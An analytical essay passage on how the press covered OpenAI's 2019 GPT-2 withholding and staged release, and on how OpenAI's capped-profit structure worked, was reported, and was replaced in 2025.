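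Writers could allude to Skynet without naming it. The eTeknix reporter assured readers that the danger of GPT-2 did not come from "a pathological hatred of humans", and added that he wasn't too worried as long as it didn't want to kill everyone. The joke only works if readers already have a murderous machine in mind. In Cursor's *An AI Too Dangerous for the Public?* (2019), from the Eindhoven University of Technology, a student described seeing the headline "The AI That's Too Dangerous to Release" and thinking "ok here we go; technology is rising against us", before learning that the subject was fake news. This is only one anecdote, but it is a clear example of a reader imagining an uprising that the reporter hadn't mentioned.

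GPT-2 supported hardly any of the five claims in a Skynet comparison, since it produced only text, and only when someone typed a prompt. It was also bad at understanding what it produced. *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?* (Mitchell, 2019) describes a test in which a program has to work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", "they" must be the lions. GPT-2 scored about 70 per cent on the standard version. When researchers at the Allen Institute for AI removed accidental clues from the sentences, its score fell to 51 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. The institute's director, Oren Etzioni, remarked that when an AI can't tell what "it" refers to, "it's hard to believe that it will take over the world".

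Reporters were using the language of danger before OpenAI changed its structure. The first "too dangerous" headlines appeared 25 days before OpenAI announced its capped-profit company, and the reporters who wrote them mostly described OpenAI as a nonprofit. Futurism was already using the joke name "ClosedAI" as a subheading in its story on the GPT-2 announcement, and Lawfare reported that some critics, who objected to OpenAI's withholding of model weights, code and data, thought it should rename itself that. The two explicit mentions of Skynet came after the new company was announced, in May and November, but neither writer mentioned the company. In August, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) called OpenAI a for-profit, but the danger it described was still fake news.

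### Journalists first

The stories came out together because OpenAI had emailed information to selected journalists under an embargo, meaning they agreed to publish nothing before a set time. This is normal practice, as The Next Web noted, and scientific journals do the same with important papers. OpenAI also let a few outlets try the model. Wired's reporters typed in "Hillary Clinton and George Soros" and got back a political conspiracy theory.

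An embargo gives reporters time to understand a complicated subject, but they write before most experts have had a chance to disagree, so the first stories rely heavily on the source's account. Delip Rao, who had worked on software for detecting fake news, thought this had happened with GPT-2. He told Vincent that "the press was primed with the narrative OpenAI set them" and that the embargo had added to the distortion. Brundage replied that OpenAI had told journalists the model often failed and had hoped they would notice the failures when they tried it. Some did, he said, "but perhaps not to the same extent we imagined".

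Researchers were annoyed that reporters had seen the model before them. Matt Gardner, who studied language software, wrote on Twitter that no researchers he knew of had seen the large model although journalists had, and concluded, "Yes, they intentionally blew it up." OpenAI had consulted some outsiders, and its post thanks several for comments on a draft, including Sam Bowman, who did the same kind of research at New York University. But reading a draft is not the same as testing the model, and Gardner seems to have been right that researchers had not been given that chance. The digital-rights group EFF made a similar criticism without taking a side on whether OpenAI should have released the model. It argued that hinting at dangers has its own risks when nobody outside can examine the evidence.

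For *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis at Oxford, Shevlane interviewed 42 people in AI research between 2019 and 2021, including a senior member of OpenAI whom he calls Cameron. Cameron said that staff had played with GPT-2 during 2018 and become uneasy as it improved, and that some people urged OpenAI not to release it before the American elections that November. Around the turn of the year, Cameron used it to generate fake news about Theresa May and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and was startled by how good it had become.

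Fear of misuse was only part of the motive. Cameron said withholding the model was also "a symbolic thing". OpenAI expected much more powerful systems within a few years and wanted researchers to practise being careful while the stakes were low. In January 2019, Google researchers published a post about a related system that listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting uses. In response, Cameron thought that others were about to start talking about this and that "we should try and frame this".

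That is almost Entman's sense of the word, since OpenAI chose risk as the aspect of the new technology it wanted people to notice first. Cameron was recalling these events at least a year later and had reason to present them favorably, but the remark is easier to believe because it isn't especially flattering.

### Was it a stunt?

The Next Web's critic, in an article mocking the affair, accused OpenAI of manipulating the press "whether intentional or not". He argued that OpenAI had sent journalists two stories in one email. The first was about a text generator that was better than earlier ones mainly because it was bigger, and the second was about whether laboratories should publish powerful AI in general. In his account, reporters combined the two and told the public that this generator was dangerous. He also blamed journalists for the headlines, though he said much of the reporting was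 good. His own publication had run *OpenAI’s new language bot is scary good at predicting text* (2019), whose full headline included the words "perhaps too good".

"Whether intentional or not" leaves open the main question, since an accidental effect would be clumsiness rather than manipulation. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) set out the theory that OpenAI knew "AI is dangerous" stories get attention and withheld the model to produce some. The embargo and the early access for reporters fit this theory, as does the fact that OpenAI benefits when people think its safety work matters. The hedged wording, the warning in the charter, and Cameron's statement that staff expected the reaction to be awful count against it. Most likely, OpenAI wanted publicity for a debate about publishing and got publicity for a scary machine instead. Brundage more or less conceded this when he told Vincent that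 OpenAI should have distinguished more precisely between what GPT-2 could do and the risks of a broader class of systems.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, gave the same explanation on Twitter the day after the announcement. "Part of the idea here is to have this conversation," he wrote, so that people could find better ways to assess such risks. He thought the open questions included who should assess them and how to judge the danger of a system whose abilities show up only in testing.

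Shevlane offers a reason why people would have suspected a stunt whatever OpenAI's motives were. The new and powerful abilities that make a system risky also earn a laboratory scientific credit, so a laboratory can hardly warn of a new danger without also claiming an achievement. University researchers already felt that company laboratories got too much credit because they were better at marketing, and they heard the warning as a claim to have done something new. The suspicion came up again, along with the GPT-2 story, in the arguments of 2026.

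Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, mocked the idea that the model was dangerous. In a tweet he labelled as trolling, he wrote that every new human can potentially spread fake news too, and asked, "Should we stop making babies then?" But OpenAI was worried about deception "at scale", whereas a person takes years to raise and types one message at a time.

Rao raised the more serious objection that the quality of the writing rarely limits a disinformation campaign, because the people running it can copy and paste from existing stories. Better prose wouldn't get spam through filters either, since those also check things like the sender's internet address and recent activity. If he was right, GPT-2 only lowered the cost of producing text that was already nearly free.

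The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* gave the best answer to him, pointing to a use where copying fails. When the American telecoms regulator invited comments on its plan to end net neutrality, somebody submitted masses of fake ones in support, which were easy to spot because they followed nearly the same format. GPT-2 could have written each one differently. On this argument, the model would add variety, which copying can't supply and which is expensive to buy from human writers.

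Even people who accepted that the threat was real disagreed about whether withholding the model would help. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine-learning research at the chip maker Nvidia, called the decision "Malicious BS" in a tweet. She argued that a government running a propaganda campaign could get the computing power needed to rebuild GPT-2, but most academics could not. In her view, OpenAI had therefore shut out the people who might have found defences while barely hindering the most likely abusers.

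Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that ten rented servers could train the full model in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with mistakes. He agreed with Anandkumar about who could afford it, but he saw a benefit in the couple of months it would take to make a copy. Security researchers who find a software flaw usually warn the people affected before publishing the details. An attack that comes without warning is called a zero-day, and Howard wasn't sure he wanted to make zero-day threats acceptable in AI. Withholding the model would delay misuse but leave fewer defences. Asked whether OpenAI should release it, he answered, "Frankly, I don't know."

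In November, Mitchell, a computer scientist, called the "too dangerous" headline overwrought. But when she typed "Vaccines have been shown to cause autism" into a half-size version of GPT-2, it produced a fluent and completely false passage about brain damage, with links to two real scientific papers that had nothing to do with vaccines or autism. She wrote that she began to understand why OpenAI had hesitated. She had needed several attempts to get a coherent passage, and even that one later contradicted itself about autism, though someone who wanted to frighten parents could have deleted the contradiction.

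### Nine months of releases

OpenAI had not announced a timetable in February. In May it updated its post and named the policy "staged release". It would publish larger versions one at a time and watch how people used each one. Meanwhile, it would share the bigger models with selected partners.

| 2019 | Largest GPT-2 available from OpenAI | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| February | 117 million weights | OpenAI withholds the three larger models |
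| May | 345 million | Partners get access to the two largest |
| August | 774 million | Two students publish their own full-size copy |
| November | 1.5 billion | OpenAI also publishes the remaining code |

(OpenAI later gave slightly higher figures for the smaller models, which is why 117 million appears in some accounts as 124 million and 345 million as 355 million.)

Staged release could work only if others cooperated, and some did. Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI models would break into seven years later, decided not to publish the large version of a model it had built on GPT-2. A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a similar model that wrote fake news, to study how to detect it. They held back the largest version at first, but gave it to researchers who asked by email. Their lead author told Shevlane that he would first look up the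 researcher's name on Google. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

The same month, two graduate students at Brown University published the weights of a full-size copy of GPT-2, which they had trained on Google's cloud computers with free research credits. Mitchell reports that they argued openness was the best defence against abuse. From then on, anyone could download a model similar to the one OpenAI was withholding. Shevlane calls staged release a partial success and estimates that it kept a model like the full GPT-2 away from malicious users for about four to seven months.

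OpenAI and its partners used the time for research. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell found that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the New York Times. A person had picked the better samples beforehand, as a propagandist would. OpenAI also reported that software for recognising machine-written text was 90 to 95 per cent accurate, and said that it needed to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate.

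Arithmetic supports that strict standard. Suppose a machine wrote 100 of the 10,000 posts on a website. A detector that is right 95 per cent of the time would catch 95 of them, but it would also flag 495 of the 9,900 posts that people wrote, so about five out of six flagged posts would be human. At 99.9 per cent, it would wrongly flag only about ten.

The August version of GPT-2 changed the mind of the critic at The Next Web. In *This AI-powered text generator is the scariest thing I've ever seen*, he recalled his earlier mockery and wrote that OpenAI had been right to delay. He feared the people who would use GPT-2, and thought they made it "more dangerous than any gun". He did not expect AI to rise up, and wrote that GPT-2 "isn't a killer robot". Both his earlier mockery and the gun comparison were exaggerated, but he was right that the danger came from how people would use it.

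On 5 November OpenAI released the full model. OpenAI's *GPT-2* (2019) acknowledged that larger language models had come out since August, and said OpenAI had kept to its plan in order to give others an example of a complete staged release. Synced (2019), a news site about AI, reported OpenAI's conclusions that people found GPT-2's output convincing, that others could adapt the model for misuse, and that detection was difficult, but that OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

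### False alarm or cheap insurance

That last finding is some evidence, though not proof, that the fear was false. The small model had been public for nine months, a half-size one for more than two months, and the students' full-size copy for about as long. If propagandists had been waiting for such a tool, some sign of them should have turned up. OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases, which is roughly consistent with Rao's argument.

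OpenAI was poorly placed to see misuse. Anyone who downloads a model can run it privately, and a successful fake comment looks like a real one. OpenAI's research had just shown that detectors weren't good enough to find such text reliably, and the company admitted that it couldn't be aware of every threat. The finding is therefore decent evidence against a large, clumsy wave of abuse, but weak evidence against abuse that was small in scale and competent. It is also little evidence of what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February, when nobody had prepared.

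The other reading is that the delay was a precaution with little downside. A precaution isn't wasted just because the harm never happens, and Brundage pointed out that publishing the model was irreversible while withholding it was not. But this defence would justify almost any precaution, including silly ones, unless the risk was reasonably likely and the downside was small. The Cornell result shows that GPT-2 could fool people, but nothing shows that many people wanted to use it for that. OpenAI itself claimed little more. In a panel discussion covered by VentureBeat's *AI Weekly*, Brundage and his colleague Amanda Askell said they weren't highly confident that the good uses would outnumber the bad.

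The public lost almost nothing by waiting nine months for the full GPT-2 model. Academics lost more, because they couldn't check OpenAI's results or study the large model unless they were partners or could raise tens of thousands of dollars. OpenAI gained a few months, some useful research on detection, and a precedent that several other groups followed. The delay probably prevented little harm in 2019, but it was more valuable as a rehearsal for stronger models, which is how Cameron described it.

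Most of the damage that critics complained about came from the announcement rather than the delay. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small organisation that works on the risks of advanced AI, had gone further by making secrecy the default for its research. This seems to have attracted far less attention outside the field, and the institute had nothing like GPT-2's story about talking unicorns to show reporters. If OpenAI had held GPT-2 back just as quietly, there would have been no "too dangerous to release" headlines, but it wouldn't have started the argument about publishing that it wanted. By June 2019 OpenAI was giving evidence to Congress on machine-made media.

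## "Capped profit": how the 2019 structure worked and how it was reported

On 11 March 2019, while researchers were still arguing about GPT-2, OpenAI announced a company called OpenAI LP. In a limited partnership, or LP, a general partner runs the business and limited partners mostly supply money or work. OpenAI's nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were the limited partners. The company employed about 100 people, most of OpenAI's staff, while the nonprofit kept the educational programmes and some policy work.

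Investors' returns above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The name "capped-profit" is slightly misleading, because the cap applied to what each investor could receive and the company's profit was not limited.

### Who was in charge

The nonprofit's board controlled the company. OpenAI wrote that the company's main legal duty was to advance the aims of its Charter, the statement of principles it had published in 2018. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". A big purple box at the start of the paperwork stated this.

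Only a minority of board members could own stakes in the company at one time. Those who did could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, such as how much to pay investors. The board had eight members in March 2019, so at most three could hold stakes, which left at least five to vote on payouts. The rule did not cover employment, and three of the eight members, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, ran the company.

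OpenAI also promised in the Charter that if another organisation with similar values was close to building AGI, it would be willing to merge with that organisation to avoid a careless race, even if investors then got nothing.

### The cap as a formula

Suppose that someone invests an amount I, that the cap is c times the investment, and that the investment eventually returns R in total. Then:

- the investor keeps min(R, cI), meaning the smaller of R and cI;
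- the nonprofit gets R − min(R, cI), meaning whatever is left.

For the first round of investors, c was 100. Someone who invested $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion. If the investment returned $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would get the remaining $500 million.

| Total return on $10 million | Investor keeps | Nonprofit gets |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | Nothing |
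| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $1.5 billion | $1 billion | $500 million |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $99 billion |

The nonprofit gets nothing unless the investment does spectacularly well, and then it gets all further returns. If it had owned a tenth of the shares instead, it would have received something in every row, but far less in the last one. OpenAI's choice makes sense if the last row is a serious possibility. The company thought it was, and expected success to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff. Anyone who thought AGI was a fantasy would expect the nonprofit to get nothing. TechCrunch compared the offer to great terms on Martian real estate.

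The 100x cap applied only to the first round. OpenAI said it would negotiate a cap with each investor and that it expected later caps to be lower, since later investors would be taking less risk.

### Why OpenAI wanted investors

OpenAI's stated reasons were the cost of computing and staff. It said the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and it had decided to grow much faster than it had planned in 2015. It also wanted to offer staff something like the shares they would get at a start-up. Sutskever, the chief scientist, wrote on Reddit that day that without a massive increase in spending on computing, there was "no way of staying at the cutting edge of AI research".

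Reporters seem to have underestimated how short of money OpenAI was. Donors had pledged $1 billion in 2015, and some articles in 2019 treated the pledge as money already received. VentureBeat wrote that OpenAI had started with $1 billion in donations, and Kahn (2019) wrote in Fortune that OpenAI felt it needed more "even with a $1 billion endowment". But OpenAI (2024) later said that the nonprofit had raised only $137 million in cash, plus at least $100 million in credits and discounts from cloud companies. In 2019, OpenAI estimated that building AGI would cost around $10 billion.

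OpenAI published those figures while arguing for another change of structure, so it had a reason to make its early years look poorly funded. But American charities have to disclose their income, so it would be foolish to invent the total. Kahn used the same kind of disclosure to show what talent cost, reporting that OpenAI had paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016. In October, Fortune (2019) gave a sense of the scale by noting that United Way, a very large privately funded charity, raised $4.6 billion a year.

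OpenAI's claim about the legal form is more doubtful. It wrote that "no pre-existing legal structure we know of strikes the right balance" between raising money and serving the mission. The public benefit corporation already existed, and by OpenAI's own later account, Musk had set one up for the company in September 2017. OpenAI adopted that form in 2025. But a public benefit corporation does not by itself limit what investors earn or put a charity in charge, and OpenAI wanted both.

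The plan was also older than the argument about GPT-2. Jack Clark, the policy director, told TechCrunch that OpenAI had been discussing the change with everyone involved for more than a year. During its dispute with Musk, OpenAI published an account saying it had realised in 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year. So the uproar over GPT-2 can't have prompted the new company. More likely, both decisions came from the belief that larger models would be much more capable. If that is true, models become more expensive to build and more worrying to publish.

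OpenAI wrote in the announcement that its day-to-day work was not changing and that it would concentrate on research, not commercial products. It hoped to work out how to make money for investors only after it had built safe AGI. The announcement did not mention closing its research, publishing fewer papers, or keeping code and model weights private.

### The first reports

TechCrunch's article was about money and motives, though its opening line, "OpenAI may not be quite so open going forward", would probably lead a reader who stopped there to expect secret research. In the last paragraph, the reporter told readers to expect important papers like those OpenAI had published before, but thought people would now be "much more justified in attributing a profit motive" to the work.

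Midway through the article, TechCrunch jokes about GPT-2, writing that the new company would do the research OpenAI was known for, "occasionally withheld in order to save the world". This is the most direct link between GPT-2 and the new company in the early coverage. It makes fun of OpenAI's opinion of itself, and the reporter plainly didn't think the world had needed saving. The article doesn't name GPT-2, so the joke would have meant little to someone who had missed the February stories.

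VentureBeat's report was the most neutral. It explained AGI, listed the people in charge and described the cap. It also reported OpenAI's concern that competition to build AGI might leave little regard for safety. The final sentence mentioned GPT-2 as "state-of-the-art but controversial", next to an unrelated piece of research, and the reporter did not connect the controversy to the company.

Tech Brew's *OpenAI, You've Changed* (2019) was a short, chatty item that portrayed OpenAI as an idealistic organization that had become interested in money. Its comment on the 100-times limit was "Bummer." It joked that readers who had "night terrors" about AGI in the wrong hands could relax, because experts thought AGI was decades away at best. The joke was about misuse, and the item didn't mention GPT-2.

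Nonprofit Quarterly (2019), a magazine for people who run charities, published the harshest of the March articles, crediting the Financial Times for the news. It mocked OpenAI for carrying "the banner for the human race" and then switching sides, and suggested calling the arrangement "partial inurement". Inurement is the American legal term for a charity's money ending up with insiders, which the law forbids. The magazine also told readers that OpenAI would cease to be a nonprofit, but this was wrong because the nonprofit still existed and controlled the company.

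Nonprofit Quarterly also gave the most space to the text generator, though without naming it. It used the program to show what computing power alone could achieve, then quoted another site's warning that people might use such programs to spread propaganda. It therefore mentioned the new company alongside a danger from AI, but never argued that the company made that danger worse. It also left out that OpenAI had withheld the program.

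### Microsoft's billion

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had heard about the new structure over dinner. According to GeekWire, he testified in Musk's later lawsuit that he found it "surprising and interesting" and had never seen anything like it. In June, he and the finance chief, Amy Hood, had asked Microsoft's board to approve the investment, warning in a memo that Google had pulled ahead by using its own equipment for training AI.

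The companies did not publish the exact terms, but Kahn got some of them by email from Brockman, OpenAI's chairman. Microsoft owned "a significant but not majority" stake and had not used its right to a seat on the nonprofit's board. Microsoft was not part of the first round, so its cap was not necessarily 100 times its investment, and OpenAI wouldn't disclose the figure. Microsoft's cloud service would be the preferred place to run OpenAI's research, so some of the billion would probably come back to Microsoft as payment for computing.

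Microsoft also became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI. Four months earlier, OpenAI had said it was concentrating on research instead of products. Brockman saw no contradiction, because OpenAI could refuse to license a technology if licensing it would harm the mission. However, OpenAI wrote in 2024 that to raise more money it had needed to show by 2020 that it could earn revenue before AGI, "so we built our first product". The need for investors quickly changed OpenAI's plans, even though nobody's returns were near a cap.

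In Kahn's account, OpenAI had been "a valiant stand" against corporate control of powerful technology, but now one of the world's most valuable companies owned part of it. Ben Recht, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, told Kahn that the nonprofit had never been for the good of mankind and was a "weird Silicon Valley vanity project".

Of these articles, Kahn's comes closest to evoking the *Terminator*, in its account of OpenAI's founding. He recalled that Musk had feared "a fleet of artificial intelligence-enhanced robots capable of destroying mankind", a phrase from Ashlee Vance's biography of Musk. But this was a fear about AI in general, and Kahn used it to explain why OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit. He described GPT-2 as one of OpenAI's achievements and did not mention the decision to withhold it, though he had explained that decision in his Bloomberg article in February.

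| Article in 2019 | Mainly about | Danger mentioned | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechCrunch, March | Money and mission | Only the joke about saving the world | Hinted at |
| VentureBeat, March | Money | A careless race to AGI | Named in the last sentence |
| Tech Brew, March | Money | AGI in the wrong hands, as a joke | Absent |
| Nonprofit Quarterly, March | Mission | Propaganda and false information | Described but not named |
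| Kahn, July | Mission and money | Musk's fear of robots | Described but not named |

None of the five mentions Skynet, and none is mainly about danger. OpenAI's announcement listed several ways in which AGI might cause rapid harm. The first, "machines pursuing goals misspecified by their operator", is much closer to Skynet than anything in the February post on GPT-2, but the reporters left it out.

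The articles give some support to the narrower claim that the new structure changed OpenAI's role in the news. The 2015 launch stories presented OpenAI as the remedy for dangerous AI, whereas four of the five articles above, all except VentureBeat's, present it as an organisation whose good intentions are now in doubt. But the problem they attribute to OpenAI is a broken promise or a large company's power over a technology, not a machine that turns on people. A comparison with Cyberdyne requires both a company with bad motives and a dangerous machine, and these writers described at most the motives. Five articles are a small sample, and later coverage may have combined the two.

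### Whether 100 times was a limit at all

TechCrunch's reporter understood why some people thought the structure was "limited" in name only. He suggested that a cap of 10 or 20 times the investment would still have allowed huge returns without looking unlimited in practice. Musk made a similar point seven years later, when he testified in his unsuccessful lawsuit that if the cap is "super high", the company is "really a for-profit" (Fortune, 2026).

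The AI researcher Alex Irpan wrote a half-hearted defence the day after the announcement, but published it later. *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* puts the cap at about what an early investor makes from "a really good startup", but below the return from an astonishingly good one. On that view, the limit was real but applied only to the kind of success OpenAI said it was aiming for. Irpan's reaction was "ehhhhhhhhh, okay". He put the chance of AGI by 2045 at only 10 per cent, but thought people who expected it sooner would reasonably want the money.

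A cap on returns can cost investors a lot even if they rarely reach it. In a hypothetical case, a $10 million investment has a 1 per cent chance of returning $10 billion and otherwise returns nothing. Without a cap, it returns $100 million on average. With a cap of 100 times the investment, the most it can return is $1 billion, so the average falls to $10 million, the amount invested. Start-up investors usually count on a few enormous successes to pay for many failures, so they would care about such a cap.

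Later events suggest that Irpan had the size about right. In October 2025 a 26 per cent stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion, which values the whole company at about $500 billion. If someone had invested when it was worth $3 billion, and later share issues had reduced their percentage holding by a third, their stake would have grown about 110 times in six and a half years. The starting valuation and the dilution are only illustrative, but an investor could clearly have reached a cap of 100 times their investment.

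The critics were right, though, that the cap gave nobody a reason to put safety ahead of revenue until returns were close to the limit. Below the cap, an investor gained from each extra dollar as in any other company. The cap determined who would get the money if OpenAI became extremely rich, and any pressure to be careful before then had to come from the Charter and the board. Adopting the cap and removing it are therefore both weak evidence of how cautious or reckless OpenAI was.

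### From 100 times to no limit

Irpan mentioned a worry that critics had raised immediately: "How do we know the 100x figure won't change to 1000x later on?" At first the caps went down, as OpenAI had said they would. In 2021 Altman said the cap was "single digits now", apparently meaning the cap for new investors. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online post that collects what is known about the caps, argues that OpenAI is better described as a company that tends to negotiate profit caps than as a capped-profit company. That seems fair, since there was never a single cap.

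Microsoft's plans fit the lower figure. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes planning papers from early 2023, by which time Microsoft had invested about $13 billion. The target was roughly seven times that amount. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, confirmed the figures in court, and GeekWire reported that he also said the return could just as easily have been zero.

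The Information and The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025. OpenAI had not publicly acknowledged the change when the post on the profit cap appeared. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would have passed 1,000 times in the late 2030s, which supports the critics' decision to question the cap in 2019.

By 2024 the cap was making it harder to raise money. In September reporters wrote that investors in OpenAI's funding round at the time would have no cap, according to a passage quoted in Tsai's *OpenAI to Become For-Profit Company*. The round raised $6.6 billion. Fortune (2024) called it the largest venture capital round in history, and added that OpenAI still had to win over investors whom the cap and the structure may have deterred. OpenAI said in December that investors on this scale needed "conventional equity", meaning ordinary shares. Under its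 plan at the time, a public benefit corporation would run the business and the nonprofit would concentrate on charity.

OpenAI gave up half of that plan in May 2025. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. In Fortune, Kopytoff's *OpenAI generates more drama with its latest reversal* (2025) reported that OpenAI had abandoned its attempt to become a more typical business, and called this a victory for the company's critics. It did not mention that the profit cap would be removed. The Information did, and described the announcement as a smart business choice that made it possible again to sell shares to the public. Both accounts were accurate in what they reported, but someone who read only Kopytoff's would have thought that the investors had lost.

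Altman explained the end of the cap in a letter to staff. He wrote that the capped structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with many successful AGI companies. This is reasonable up to a point, because if several companies share the profits from AGI, none of them is likely to earn the almost unlimited sums that the cap was meant to redirect. But investors would hardly have objected so much to a limit they never expected to reach. Perhaps both points are true, since a later investor with a cap of seven times its investment could have reached it without OpenAI becoming dominant.

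### What replaced the cap

OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The company became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation holds 26 per cent of the shares, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the other 47 per cent. All hold the same ordinary stock, with no cap on returns. The Foundation also holds a warrant entitling it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI has described the number of additional shares only as "significant".

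Taylor (2025), the board's chair, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". This is a fair description, because under the old formula the nonprofit had to wait until investors had reached their caps. It now owns a quarter of the company, and it promptly committed $25 billion to health research and protection against the risks of AI.

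The new arrangement gives the nonprofit more than the old one if OpenAI does moderately well, but less if it does extremely well, which is the case the cap was meant for. Suppose the old caps would have let investors and employees take out a combined $300 billion (the true total is not public). If the company eventually returned $350 billion, the nonprofit would have received $50 billion under the old rule, while its 26 per cent share under the new one would be worth $91 billion. The two rules give the same amount at about $405 billion. If OpenAI returned $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9.7 trillion under the old rule, compared with $2.6 trillion under the new one, plus whatever the warrant adds.

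Publications described the same change differently. The BBC's headline, "OpenAI completes shift to becoming for-profit", suggested that a nonprofit had just become a business, although the business had existed since 2019. Fortune (2025) more carefully called the result "a more traditional for-profit corporation" and noted that the nonprofit still controlled it. An article from Tufts University's Fletcher School argued that, with only 26 per cent of the shares, the nonprofit's board had in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control.

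The Fletcher article seems to confuse owning a company with controlling it. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can replace them at any time. The overlap between the two boards is a better reason to doubt its control. Seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board at the start, so they were largely supervising themselves. The eighth, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, attends the company's board meetings without a vote, and OpenAI promised that a second director would move to the same role within a year.

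In 2019, everyone who invested signed a statement that the mission outranked their money. Under the new structure, the company has to weigh the two against each other. OpenAI's description of the new structure also doesn't include a rule like the earlier one that barred board members with stakes from voting on payouts, although the company may have kept something similar in its internal rules. These changes are harder to fit into a headline than the loss of the cap, but they probably matter more to how carefully OpenAI behaves.

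## Whether secrecy and profit make a developer more dangerous

Many critics treat OpenAI's secrecy and its investors as evidence that its AI is dangerous. They rarely set out the reasoning in full, but it seems to go roughly like this:

1. A developer that owes investors a return will race to build powerful AI before its rivals do.
2. If it also works in secret, nobody outside can check what it is doing.
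3. AI that people build in a hurry and without checks is more likely to cause a disaster.
4. So a closed, profit-seeking developer is itself the threat.

Elon Musk emphasized this argument when he sued OpenAI. *Complaint* (Musk, 2024) describes his alarm when Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. He believed AGI would be a "particularly acute and noxious danger" in the hands of a giant private company. He said he had agreed to fund OpenAI on the condition that it share its research and technology openly and focus on safety instead of profits.

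The three statements do not fully support the conclusion. If careful, open development of a system carried a 2 per cent risk of disaster, and hurried, secret development a 3 per cent risk, hurry and secrecy would matter a good deal, but two-thirds of the danger would remain whoever built the system. To call the developer itself the threat, a critic would have to show that most of the risk comes from how the developer works, and nobody has figures for that.

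### Three meanings of "closed"

A critic who calls a developer closed may mean that it doesn't publish its research, that it withholds model weights and code, or that private investors control it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, similarly called openness "not a binary variable, but a vector with multiple dimensions". A developer can be open about its code, data, safety techniques or goals, and he argued that each kind of openness has different consequences.

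OpenAI has moved in different directions on the three:

| Step | Research | Weights and code | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018: Charter | OpenAI expects to publish less, except on safety, policy and standards | No promise either way | None yet |
| June 2020: GPT-3 interface | A long paper describes the model | Withheld; customers send text to OpenAI's computers and get text back | Returns capped; Microsoft has invested $1 billion |
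| September 2020: Microsoft licence | No change | Microsoft becomes the only outside company with access to the model itself | Microsoft can build GPT-3 into its products |
| March 2023: GPT-4 | Size, data and training methods undisclosed | Withheld | Microsoft has recently agreed to invest about $10 billion more |
| August 2025: two open-weight models | A paper describes their design but not their training data | Anyone can download the weights | OpenAI is preparing to remove the cap |

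OpenAI's Charter cited safety and security as reasons for publishing less, but by 2020 the company was giving business reasons too. It said that selling access to GPT-3 would pay for research, that few customers could run so large a model themselves, and that it could cut off anyone who abused the interface. The "GPT-4 Technical Report" cited both competition and safety as reasons for leaving out details about the model. It is hard for outsiders to tell how much each reason counted.

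News stories often blur the difference between publishing a model's weights and giving people access to it. Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman* reported that OpenAI released GPT-3, which it called "ChatGPT-3", to the world like the earlier models. OpenAI had published GPT-2's weights, but it never published GPT-3's and instead let people apply to use the model. The same article called Microsoft a "dark lord".

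Secrecy and profit don't reliably go together. Bostrom noted in 2017 that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest AI research and gave away software for building AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which keeps its research secret by default, is a nonprofit. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of a language model for the first time since GPT-2, two months before it completed the restructuring that ended the limit on investors' returns. Treating "closed" as a single property therefore leads to contradictory conclusions about whether OpenAI was becoming safer or more dangerous that summer.

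### Investors and the race

The journalist Karen Hao made the best-known case that money had changed OpenAI. She spent three days at OpenAI's office and interviewed nearly three dozen people, including current and former employees, for *The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI's bid to save the world*, which MIT Technology Review published in February 2020. She concluded that competitiveness and the need for ever more funding had eroded OpenAI's ideals of transparency, openness and collaboration. Musk responded on Twitter that OpenAI should be more open.

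Some people involved with OpenAI had expected this. sdan (2024) posted a copy of emails between the founders on GitHub. In one from January 2018, an adviser whose name is blacked out told Musk that a for-profit OpenAI would probably attract a lot of investment, but that investors "might exert too much pressure in the wrong directions". Musk forwarded the email, calling it "exactly right". The adviser proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would have made OpenAI dependent on Tesla's shareholders.

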